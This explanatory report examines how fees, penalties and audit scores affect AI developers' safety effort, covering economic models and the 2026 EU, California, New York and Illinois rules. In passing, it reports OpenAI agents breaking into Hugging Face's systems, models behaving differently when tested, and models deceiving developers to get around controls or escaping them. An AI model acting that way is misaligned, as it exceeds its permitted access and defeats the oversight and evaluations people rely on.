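# How fees, penalties and audit scores affect the safety effort of AI developers

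## How a fee, a penalty or a score enters a developer's decision

Fees, penalties and audit scores tie money, or the prospect of it, to how an AI developer handles safety. A developer here means a company that trains large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most of what these companies do about safety is still voluntary, but a few governments have started to require some of it by law. Since January 2026, California has allowed civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish required safety documents, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It matters to the public whether a developer responds to such rules by making its systems safer or only by looking compliant.

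A fee is a charge that a developer owes even without a breach, for example to fund a regulator or an audit. A penalty is a charge for a breach, and the developer pays it only if somebody detects and sanctions the breach. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability that the breach is detected and sanctioned.

An audit score is a grade, number or rank that an assessor gives to a developer or a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes audits as formal reviews of how a model performs or of whether a company follows its standards and procedures. A score affects a developer only when somebody acts on it. A regulator may tie a fee to the score or set a pass mark, the lowest score that satisfies a rule, and customers may read the score and switch to another developer. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which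 six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, each company is to have an outside auditor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the results. A poor audit result under the accord therefore has very little effect on a company unless its board acts on it.

Safety effort is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer puts into making a system less likely to cause harm. Compliance effort is what it puts into meeting a rule or raising a score, whether or not harm falls. The two overlap. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities because a rule requires it, then retrains the model on the findings, has done both. If it files the test report and changes nothing, its effort was mostly compliance. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a formal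 model of a company selling AI systems, similarly separates being easy to audit, which helps the seller meet its buyers' purchasing requirements, from mitigation, which reduces harm. Proxy compliance is when a firm meets the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

Much of the harm from an AI system falls on people who neither built nor bought it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of somebody using an image model to make intimate pictures of a person without consent, a market failure in which the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. They note that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that weighs only its own profit will therefore put much less effort into safety than would be best for society as a whole.

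Competition adds to the problem because safety effort takes time as well as money. A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. People in the industry say so too. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

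Gan puts numbers on this pressure in a formal model. Each AI lab chooses what share of its computing power goes into making models more capable. Faster research brings a commercial prize closer but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's business. How large a cut in cumulative danger must a lab see before it will accept one more month of delay? For competing labs the answer is

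N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) the strength with which a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the hurdle comes to about 8.3% a month. Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 points of that. Another 0.50 arises because each lab counts its own stake in avoiding catastrophe and ignores the stakes of its two rivals. The remaining 7.5 come from the prize, which a lab can win only at the others' expense. If one rule set the pace for all three together, the hurdle would be 0.25%, since a shared delay leaves everyone's odds where they were.

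The 7.5% hurdle depends a lot on how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research and that full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, then calculated how strong the contest would have to be to produce that behaviour. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the hurdle drops to 1.7%. The comparison also leaves out the losses of everyone outside the labs.

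Gan's main calculation fixes safety effort at 5% of computing power. When Gan instead requires 25% from every lab, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. The extra safety work helps in this model, but the racing labs offset some of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. With the same 25% safety share and a common limit on research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

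Outcomes other than racing are possible even in theory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Two firms that start level do not sustain a permanent joint slowdown in this case. At intermediate hazard, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

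Competition can also lead firms to invest more in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The agencies bear the cost of the chatbot's mistakes, so each invests in safety to get its costs below the others', and together they generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because the prices it negotiates capture only part of the value of its safety work to customers. The model covers accidents such as toxic replies and unqualified legal advice but excludes catastrophes, which probably explains much of the contrast with Gan. Competition seems to increase safety effort when firms pay for their own accidents, and to reduce it when an accident would harm everyone and the reward goes to the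 first firm to succeed.

### What one more unit of effort is worth

A developer's safety effort depends on the marginal incentive, which is what the developer gains or saves from one more unit of effort. A large charge that doesn't change this incentive can leave safety effort unchanged.

A hypothetical developer earns 20 before it does any safety work, and each unit of safety effort costs it 3. The first unit saves it 5 in lawsuits, outages and lost customers, the second 3.5, the third 2.5 and the fourth 1.5. With no charge, the developer buys two units, because the third would cost more than it saves. The table shows its profit under three charges, with the best result in each column in bold.

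| Units of safety effort | No charge | Fixed fee of 10 | Charge of 10, minus 1 per unit | Charge of 10, plus 1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 22 | 12 | 13 | **11** |
| 2 | **22.5** | **12.5** | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 | **15** | 9 |
| 4 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 6.5 |

The fixed fee subtracts 10 from every row, so two units remain the best choice. When the charge falls by 1 for each unit, the third unit brings in 3.5 (the original 2.5 plus the 1 saved on the charge) and costs 3, so the developer buys it. When the charge rises by 1 for each unit, even the second unit no longer brings in enough to cover its cost.

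In symbols, the developer chooses effort e to maximise B(e) − C(e) − T(e), where B is its own benefit from effort, C is the cost and T is the charge. It stops adding effort where B′(e) − T′(e) = C′(e), with the prime marking the change from one more unit of effort. A fixed fee has T′ = 0, so it drops out of this condition whatever its size.

Charging a bigger or more capable company more does not by itself weaken its marginal incentive to work on safety. That incentive weakens when safety work, or the good results that come from it, raises the company's bill.

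A fixed fee could still lead a developer to close or move abroad if its profits were small. If the developer earned 5 to begin with instead of 20, its best profit would be 7.5 before the fee and minus 2.5 after it. The arithmetic also assumes that a firm can fund any work that pays for itself. A young company short of cash might cut safety staff to cover the fee.

Tsoy makes a similar distinction between two kinds of price that businesses pay a supplier to use a model, though no regulator is involved. A price per token (a small unit of text) adds to the cost of every sale and so reduces sales, while a flat subscription does not affect production decisions. Tsoy compares the first to a tax on each unit sold and the second to a lump-sum tax.

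### When complying is the cheaper course

With a penalty, the developer compares the cost of obeying a rule with the likely cost of breaking it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the basic condition. A firm complies if

k < ρ·(F + L)

where k is the cost of complying, F the penalty, L the reputational loss that comes with a sanction, and ρ (rho) the probability that the firm ends up sanctioned. Suppose that compliance costs 4, the penalty is 30, the reputational loss is 10 and ρ is 0.15. Breaking the rule then costs 0.15 × 40 = 6 on average, of which 4.5 is the expected penalty, and the firm complies. If the regulator loses half its inspectors and ρ drops to 0.05, the average cost of a breach is 2 and the firm does better to take the risk. The break-even probability is 0.10.

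For an AI developer, k has to include the cost of delay. If the required tests delay a release and the delay costs 5 in lost customers, k rises from 4 to 9 and the original penalty no longer deters non-compliance. The condition also treats compliance as all or nothing, so a developer that has reached the pass mark gains nothing from the rule by doing more safety work.

The formula multiplies reputational loss by the same probability as the penalty, which suits damage that follows an official finding. But bad publicity can come much sooner. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control over its models. This allegation is not an official finding, but it may damage OpenAI's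 reputation immediately, whereas a penalty would require California's Attorney General to take up the matter.

### How charges misfire

Firms may leave or arrange their affairs so that the rule doesn't apply to them. In Tsoy's model, a very strict safety requirement can drive the supplier out of the market or deter its customers from using AI at all. Bengio and colleagues say that companies may relocate to escape stricter rules. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that severe penalties combined with unclear rules lead companies that stay to give up uses the regulator would have allowed. The burden may also be uneven. In the studies of the European Union's data protection law that Darapaneni and colleagues summarise, technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%, and small firms bore most of the cost.

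Developers may also shift their effort to whatever the assessor measures. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "compliance theatre" for cases where an audit passes while the harm continues. If a regulator counts written policies and training sessions, companies will produce many of both, even if the harm continues. AI also has a version of this problem that other industries lack. According to Bengio and colleagues, models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a good score may overstate how safely a model behaves in public use.

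A developer that expects a penalty for a bad finding has a reason not to look for one, or not to record it. It can also have a reason to hide good results, if strong performance now leads to a harder standard later (the ratchet effect). Developers keep many internal test results private, but this is poor evidence that charges cause concealment, because commercial secrecy explains at least some of it.

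### What stands in for direct evidence

There is little direct evidence of how AI developers respond to fees, penalties or scores, because the laws are new. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on whether AI risk management practices of any kind work in the real world, partly because incident reporting is patchy. The rest of the evidence comes from formal models, laboratory experiments and the record of other regulated industries.

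The results of formal models depend on their assumptions, which can leave out the difficulty being studied. Tsoy, for example, finds that larger fines for accidents raise safety investment, but assumes that the safety rules are perfectly enforced. Other industries provide evidence from firms paying real money, but many of these industries can hold a product to a measurable standard of reliability, which nobody can yet do for a large AI model.

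Experiments can test whether people take more care when they stand to lose more from carelessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round a participant chose a safe move, worth one step, or an unsafe move, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves raised the participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move. Participants were more likely to choose it when their opponent had just done so, although this result comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. The participants were not developers, and the setback was a rule of the game that applied only to those who won or tied, so it only loosely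 resembles a fine. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that raising a firm's own expected losses will make it more careful when it sees a rival neglecting safety.

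## What developers can be charged and audited for in 2026

The European Union and California can already fine developers of large AI models for breaking their safety rules. New York and Illinois will be able to do so from 1 January 2027. Both states will also bill developers for the cost of administering their laws. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

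The three states target almost the same companies. In New York and Illinois, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California uses the same revenue threshold, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a short report on each new model, and are exempt from the penalties of $1 million or more.

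| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers a charge | Maximum | Audit duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Breaking the Act's rules for these models; withholding or misstating information; refusing access for an evaluation; ignoring a requested measure | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in Article 101, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself | Commission's powers apply since 2 August 2026 |
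| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A missing document; a misleading statement; an unreported incident; a breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | None | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same four breaches; no current disclosure statement; a yearly or other periodic share of the regulator's costs, due without any breach | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day over the disclosure statement; no cap on the cost share | None | 1 January 2027 |
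| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | As in New York, and also failure to have an audit done | As in New York | Yearly, by an independent third party | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | None for developers | None | None; hiring a designated auditor is optional | State must set its criteria by 1 January 2028 |

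### Fines in the European Union

*Article 101* of the AI Act (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission fine companies that provide general-purpose models. The limit is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The rule applies wherever the company has its headquarters, and it covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

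The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for these models. According to the legal commentary site Mondaq (2026), those rules cover subjects including technical documentation, copyright policies, information for businesses that build on the model, and the reduction of systemic risk. The Commission can also fine a company for its conduct during an investigation, such as giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine for such conduct is the same as for breaking the rules themselves.

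Of the laws in the table, Article 101 comes closest to rewarding a developer for being safer, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach when it sets a fine. A developer already in breach can therefore expect a smaller fine if it limits the damage or fixes the problem sooner. A developer that clearly meets the rules saves nothing on fines by doing more, although one that is unsure what the Commission will demand may do extra work to make sure it complies.

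The Commission must also take into account any commitments a company has made under a code of practice, a voluntary set of standards that supports the Act. Article 101 doesn't specify how much these commitments should affect a fine. A company that kept its commitments would presumably be fined less than one that made none, but a company that broke them might be fined more. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

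The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining these powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, while *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September. One group of requests covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

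These requests mainly give a company a reason to keep good records and answer accurately. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Businesses that build on a model can also alert the office to a breach by filing a complaint against the model's developer.

According to Mondaq, the rules differ for AI systems, such as chatbots, that the AI Office supervises because the same company made both the system and the underlying model. The company may ignore a simple request for information from the office, but it can be fined if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. A company with something awkward to explain may therefore prefer not to reply until the office issues a formal decision.

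### What the state penalties reward

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, set the pattern for New York and Illinois. Its penalty section (*Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026, published by the legal database Counsel Stack) covers a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat that list almost word for word, and the Illinois act adds failing to have an audit done. In all three states, the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

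The framework is a public document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois define this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct by the model, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

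Most of the required documents describe safety work that a developer has already done or plans to do. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of the risk from using its models internally. A developer avoids the penalty tied to these documents by filing them complete and on time. Finding and fixing one more dangerous behaviour does not reduce that penalty, though it may look better to customers who read the summary.

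The duty to follow one's own framework has more effect on safety work, because it lets the state enforce a promise that was voluntary. It also makes ambitious promises riskier, so a cautious lawyer would advise developers to promise less. For example, a developer that tests a new model for six weeks has broken its framework if it promised eight weeks, but not if it promised four.

The New York and Illinois laws set some limits on how little a developer can promise. They list ten subjects that every framework has to cover, including the security of unreleased models and the use of outside evaluators. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while Illinois requires them to describe only how they approach it, which leaves more room for vague wording. In both states a developer can weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification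 within 30 days. Publishing them could be embarrassing, but a developer avoids the penalty for breaking a promise if it weakens the promise first.

Developers also face a penalty for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

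The incident rules penalize developers for failing to report. In New York and Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that causes a serious accident and reports it on time owes no penalty under these rules, although the victims may still be able to sue under other laws. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so filing one doesn't automatically expose the developer to bad publicity.

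Many near misses fall outside the definition. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone, and the damage is well below $1 billion, its developer probably has to report the incident only if the model also deceived the developer to get around its controls. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk and have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Amendments to SB 53 similarly narrowed California's definition by limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

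Legislators also reduced the amounts. The maximum in SB 53 was earlier $10 million, according to the same committee analysis, and is $1 million in the law today. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which an amendment cut to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed that first version in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected at the time that the bill put broad duties on developers without being specific enough.

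The limits apply to each violation, so penalties can add up. A developer that committed five violations could owe up to $5 million in California and $13 million in New York or Illinois. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $13 million is 0.13% of that total.

### Fees for running the law

New York and Illinois will also charge large frontier developers a fee. New York's fee pays for a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's goes to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which can also recover any shortfall from earlier years. California's SB 53 has no such fee (MultiState, a policy tracker, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

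Each developer owes a "pro rata" share of the costs, but neither law defines what the share is proportional to. The costs could be split equally or according to revenue. New York's office has the power to write detailed rules and could use them to settle the question.

Whether the costs are split equally or by revenue, the fee has very little effect on the marginal incentive to work on safety. Suppose five developers split the costs equally and one has an accident that costs the office an extra $500,000 to examine. The developer responsible pays $100,000 of this and its four competitors pay the rest, so preventing the accident would have saved it only $100,000 in fees. With a split by revenue, its share would depend on its sales. Under either split, a developer's share doesn't fall with a good safety record or rise with a strong test result.

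Developers must also file a disclosure statement with their ownership and contact details, every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. But a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed the statement and paid its fee. Losing access to either state would probably matter much more than the daily penalty.

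### Illinois's audits and California's optional verifiers

Illinois is the first state to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

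The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for frameworks, public reports and related matters. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The report contains no grade. It also doesn't have to measure how dangerous a model is, so its value as evidence about safety depends heavily on what the developer promised in its framework.

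The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send one to the state's Attorney General, who can sue if the report describes a breach of the framework. An unfavourable report carries no penalty itself, so the audit works mainly by making breaches more likely to be discovered. As a hypothetical example, if an audit raised the chance of a $1 million penalty from 5% to 50%, the expected penalty would rise from $50,000 to $500,000.

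Employees are another source of information. The Illinois General Assembly barred developers from retaliating against safety staff who report violations to the state, and required large developers to give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

In practice, the developer can limit what the audit shows. It can redact trade secrets from the published report. It must let the auditor see the unredacted material, but can insist that the auditor read it on site and take no copies. The law restricts financial ties between the developer and the auditor, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result.

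California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that date would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. MultiState reports that New York's RAISE Act also originally required developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed this. Illinois's audit deadline is 2028, two years before the date California had proposed.

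On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state designation for independent verification organizations, private auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in the bill tracker GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire such an auditor. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply for the designation, what standards they must meet and when they can lose it.

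A developer's main legal benefit from having an audit would come in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer had an audit under the state's standards is relevant to the case but does not decide it. Under the first version of the bill, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time of the injury, unless the other side proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). That would have given developers a strong reason to get the certificate, but less reason to do anything beyond what it required. The enacted rule gives them a weaker reason to have an audit, but a court can still consider how carefully they behaved.

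Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The register may help developers and customers find a competent auditor, but neither it nor the new designation makes audits compulsory. Connecticut also has a pilot of independent verification organizations.

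### Bills and promises that are not law

US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. Mills reports that the bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce, with the power to set enforceable standards. Penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October.

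A daily penalty gives a developer a reason to end a breach quickly. At the proposed maximum, a single violation would pass the $1 million limit in the state laws after four days and reach $7.5 million after 30. The penalty would encourage safety work more if the board's standards required better protections in the models themselves than if they required paperwork, because developers would mainly speed up whatever the standards required.

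A federal law of this kind could also change how companies comply in Illinois. The state can let developers follow an equivalent federal law instead of its own, as long as the federal law includes audits that are at least as strict. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rules would also violate the Illinois law. New York has a similar option, but only for incident reports.

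A draft bill that circulated in the House of Representatives in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would block state laws on AI development for three years but let states keep regulating how people deploy and use AI. Depending on how courts read that distinction, the bill could suspend much of what New York and Illinois are about to start enforcing.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and has no penalties of its own. But a large frontier developer that falsely claimed to have acted on an auditor's safety findings might break state rules against misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

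### Fines and graded scores so far

No regulator appears to have fined an AI developer under these laws yet. New York and Illinois can't, because their laws have not taken effect. In the EU, the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, and Mondaq describes the August requests as a step before formal proceedings.

The situation in California is less certain because its law, SB 53, has been in force only since January. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of the kind of breach the law covers, and the allegation could lead to a penalty.

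None of these laws ties a fee or a penalty to a graded score either. The closest is the Illinois auditor's finding on whether a developer has substantially complied, which is more like a pass/fail result than a graded score. A developer that barely complies would get the same finding as one that goes far beyond the rules, and their safety records would not affect their fees.

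## Choosing between the model maker and the companies that build on it

The penalties in California, New York and Illinois fall on the companies that train large models. But many people use those models through other companies' products, and those companies make safety decisions too. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The company that trains the underlying model runs general tests on it and builds in safeguards. The software company then checks it on clinical material, arranges human review and monitors errors. A regulator could set requirements for either company or both.

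Laufer worries that if regulators target only the software company, because it knows how its customers use the product, the model maker would do less to make its model safe. He compares this to a food law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but exempts their suppliers, who could then relax their own checks.

### A game between two firms

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this response in a formal model with one model maker and one downstream firm. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the maker's model, the downstream firm's finished product, or both. The maker then chooses its model's safety level, which the downstream firm can raise but not lower. Finally, the firms sell the product and share the revenue. Either firm can walk away, but then both earn nothing. Penalties are strict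 enough that neither firm ever chooses to miss a floor.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms work on. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds, so two units cost four times as much as one. The profits are

maker: δ·r·s₁ − c₀·s₀²

downstream firm: (1 − δ)·r·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²

where s₀ is the safety level the maker reaches, s₁ the level of the finished product, r the revenue from each unit of safety, δ (delta) the maker's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ the two firms' cost coefficients.

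To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that the firms split revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 2 units of revenue, and both cost coefficients are 1. The maker then earns s₁ − s₀², and the downstream firm earns s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)².

The downstream firm moves last, so its choice comes first in the calculation. Adding x brings it x in revenue and costs it x², so its best choice is 0.5, whatever the maker has done. The maker can predict this, so it expects the product to reach s₀ + 0.5 and its own profit to be s₀ + 0.5 − s₀², which is highest at s₀ = 0.5. Without any rules, the product therefore reaches 1.0 and each firm earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

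Suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.9 for the downstream firm only. That firm's best response is to bring the product to 0.9 or s₀ + 0.5, whichever is higher, as long as it doesn't make a loss. If the maker does nothing, the downstream firm has to add the full 0.9 itself. It still earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, so it stays in the market. The maker earns 0.9 by doing nothing, more than the 0.75 it earned before, so it puts no effort into safety. The product ends at 0.9, which is less safe than with no rule.

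With floors of 0.6 for the maker and 1.2 for the downstream firm, the maker's best response is 0.6, because going a little higher would cost it money without making the product any safer. The downstream firm would stop at 1.1 without its floor, so it has to add 0.1. Each firm earns 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84. The table adds two more cases, worked out the same way.

| Floor on maker | Floor on product | Maker reaches | Downstream firm adds | Product | Maker's profit | Downstream profit |
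|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A floor of 1.2 on the product alone makes it as safe as the pair of floors does, but it leaves the downstream firm with no profit, because the maker does only enough safety work to keep that firm in business. If the regulator also charged the downstream firm a fixed fee of 0.2, the maker would have to raise its own safety level from 0.10 to 0.20 to stop that firm from leaving. The product would stay at 1.2, so the fee would only shift some of the safety work from the downstream firm to the maker.

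### When a weak floor backfires

In this example, a floor on the downstream firm reduces safety only if it lies between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the maker earns more by carrying on as before. At 1.0 or above, the product is at least as safe as it was without the rule. A floor just above 0.75 reduces safety the most, by almost a quarter.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor of this kind exists for any revenue and cost coefficients, provided that costs are quadratic and both firms get a share of the revenue. The floor has to be just below the level the product would have reached without it. They find that the harmful range is wider when the maker gets more of the revenue. If the maker's share in the example were a quarter instead of a half, the range would shrink to between 0.875 and 1.0.

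In the model, a rule for the maker alone never backfires, but rules for both the maker and the product can if the maker's floor is too low. With the 0.9 floor on the product, a maker required to reach only 0.3 would still cut its effort to that minimum, because it would earn 0.81 there and 0.75 by staying at 0.5. A minimum of 0.4 would prevent this, since the maker would earn only 0.74 by cutting back. So the maker's floor can protect safety even when it is lower than what the maker does voluntarily.

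Renegotiating how the firms share revenue may not avoid the problem. In the original 2025 version of the paper, the firms agree on a split after learning the rule but before investing. In one of its examples, the product would reach a safety level of 0.50 without a rule, and the regulator sets a floor of 0.49. If the firms choose the split that maximises their combined profit, the maker's share rises from 50% to about 88%, and each firm does half of the safety work. The larger share gives the maker a reason to contribute, but not to exceed the floor, so the product still ends at 0.49. The downstream firm's profit falls to zero.

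The original version proved the backfiring result only for firms that work on safety alone, and relied on simulations for firms that also invest in performance. In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues extended the proof to firms that do both and removed bargaining from the main order of play. The journal version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026), keeps these changes but makes more cautious claims. It acknowledges that the range of harmful floors can be narrow, and presents the results as possibilities, not measurements of real policy. In its simulations with bargaining, backfiring occurs in few cases and has modest effects on safety, while floors that benefit both firms are more common.

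The extended proof requires that the firms would put some effort into both safety and performance without a rule. It allows work on one to make the other cheaper, or somewhat more expensive. If the firms would invest only in performance, safety would start at zero and no floor could lower it. (The journal's theorem places the harmful floor just below the maker's own voluntary level. This appears to be a misprint, because the effect needs a floor just below the level of the finished product.)

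### Why both firms may want a rule

Floors of 0.6 and 1.2 leave both firms better off, but a voluntary agreement to do the same extra work would fail because the downstream firm moves last. Suppose each firm promises to add 0.6. When the downstream firm's turn comes, adding 0.6 instead of 0.5 would cost it 0.11 and bring in only 0.10, so it breaks the promise. The maker anticipates this and ignores its own promise too, since it would earn 0.75 by doing so and 0.74 by keeping it.

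The two floors make the agreement enforceable. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device, and the firms would be willing to pay for it. Without the floors, both firms do too little safety work because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue. In the example, a single company that owned both stages would raise the product's safety level to 2.0.

When safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, however, raising both floors may not increase profits, because the firms already have good reasons to invest in both. The original paper suggests that the need for commitment may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. That is plausible, but companies may also support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, and a model with no rivals can't separate the two motives.

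Laufer and colleagues look for similar behaviour in other industries. Investigations have documented fatal crashes involving contractors that deliver for Amazon under its strict financial and management policies. Amazon denies liability and says the contractors are responsible. This looks like a large company pushing safety duties onto smaller ones. But the case only illustrates the theory and doesn't test it, because nobody knows how much Amazon would have spent on safety under different rules.

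The other comparison, with court rulings on online services in the 1990s, is less close. One US court held Prodigy liable for its users' posts because it moderated them, while another cleared CompuServe, which did not moderate. Those rulings discouraged companies from trying to make their services safer, whereas in the paper's model, the AI's maker cuts back on safety work because it knows another firm will do it.

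### What changes when several firms compete

Backfiring does not occur in Tsoy's model of one supplier and several competing customers. The supplier first decides how much safety work to do. Each customer then negotiates an access fee, adds safety work of its own and competes with the others for sales. Safety work here means collecting data and training the AI model on it, and each additional batch of data reduces accidents by less than the one before.

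Each customer aims for a target level of safety, at which one more unit of work costs as much as it saves in accidents. If the supplier has covered part of the target, the customer does the rest. The target is

(β·b·A/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b is the cost of accidents that more safety data could prevent, A is how strongly a customer's profit depends on its costs, λ (lambda) is the price of a unit of safety work, and β (beta) is how quickly accidents fall as the data grow.

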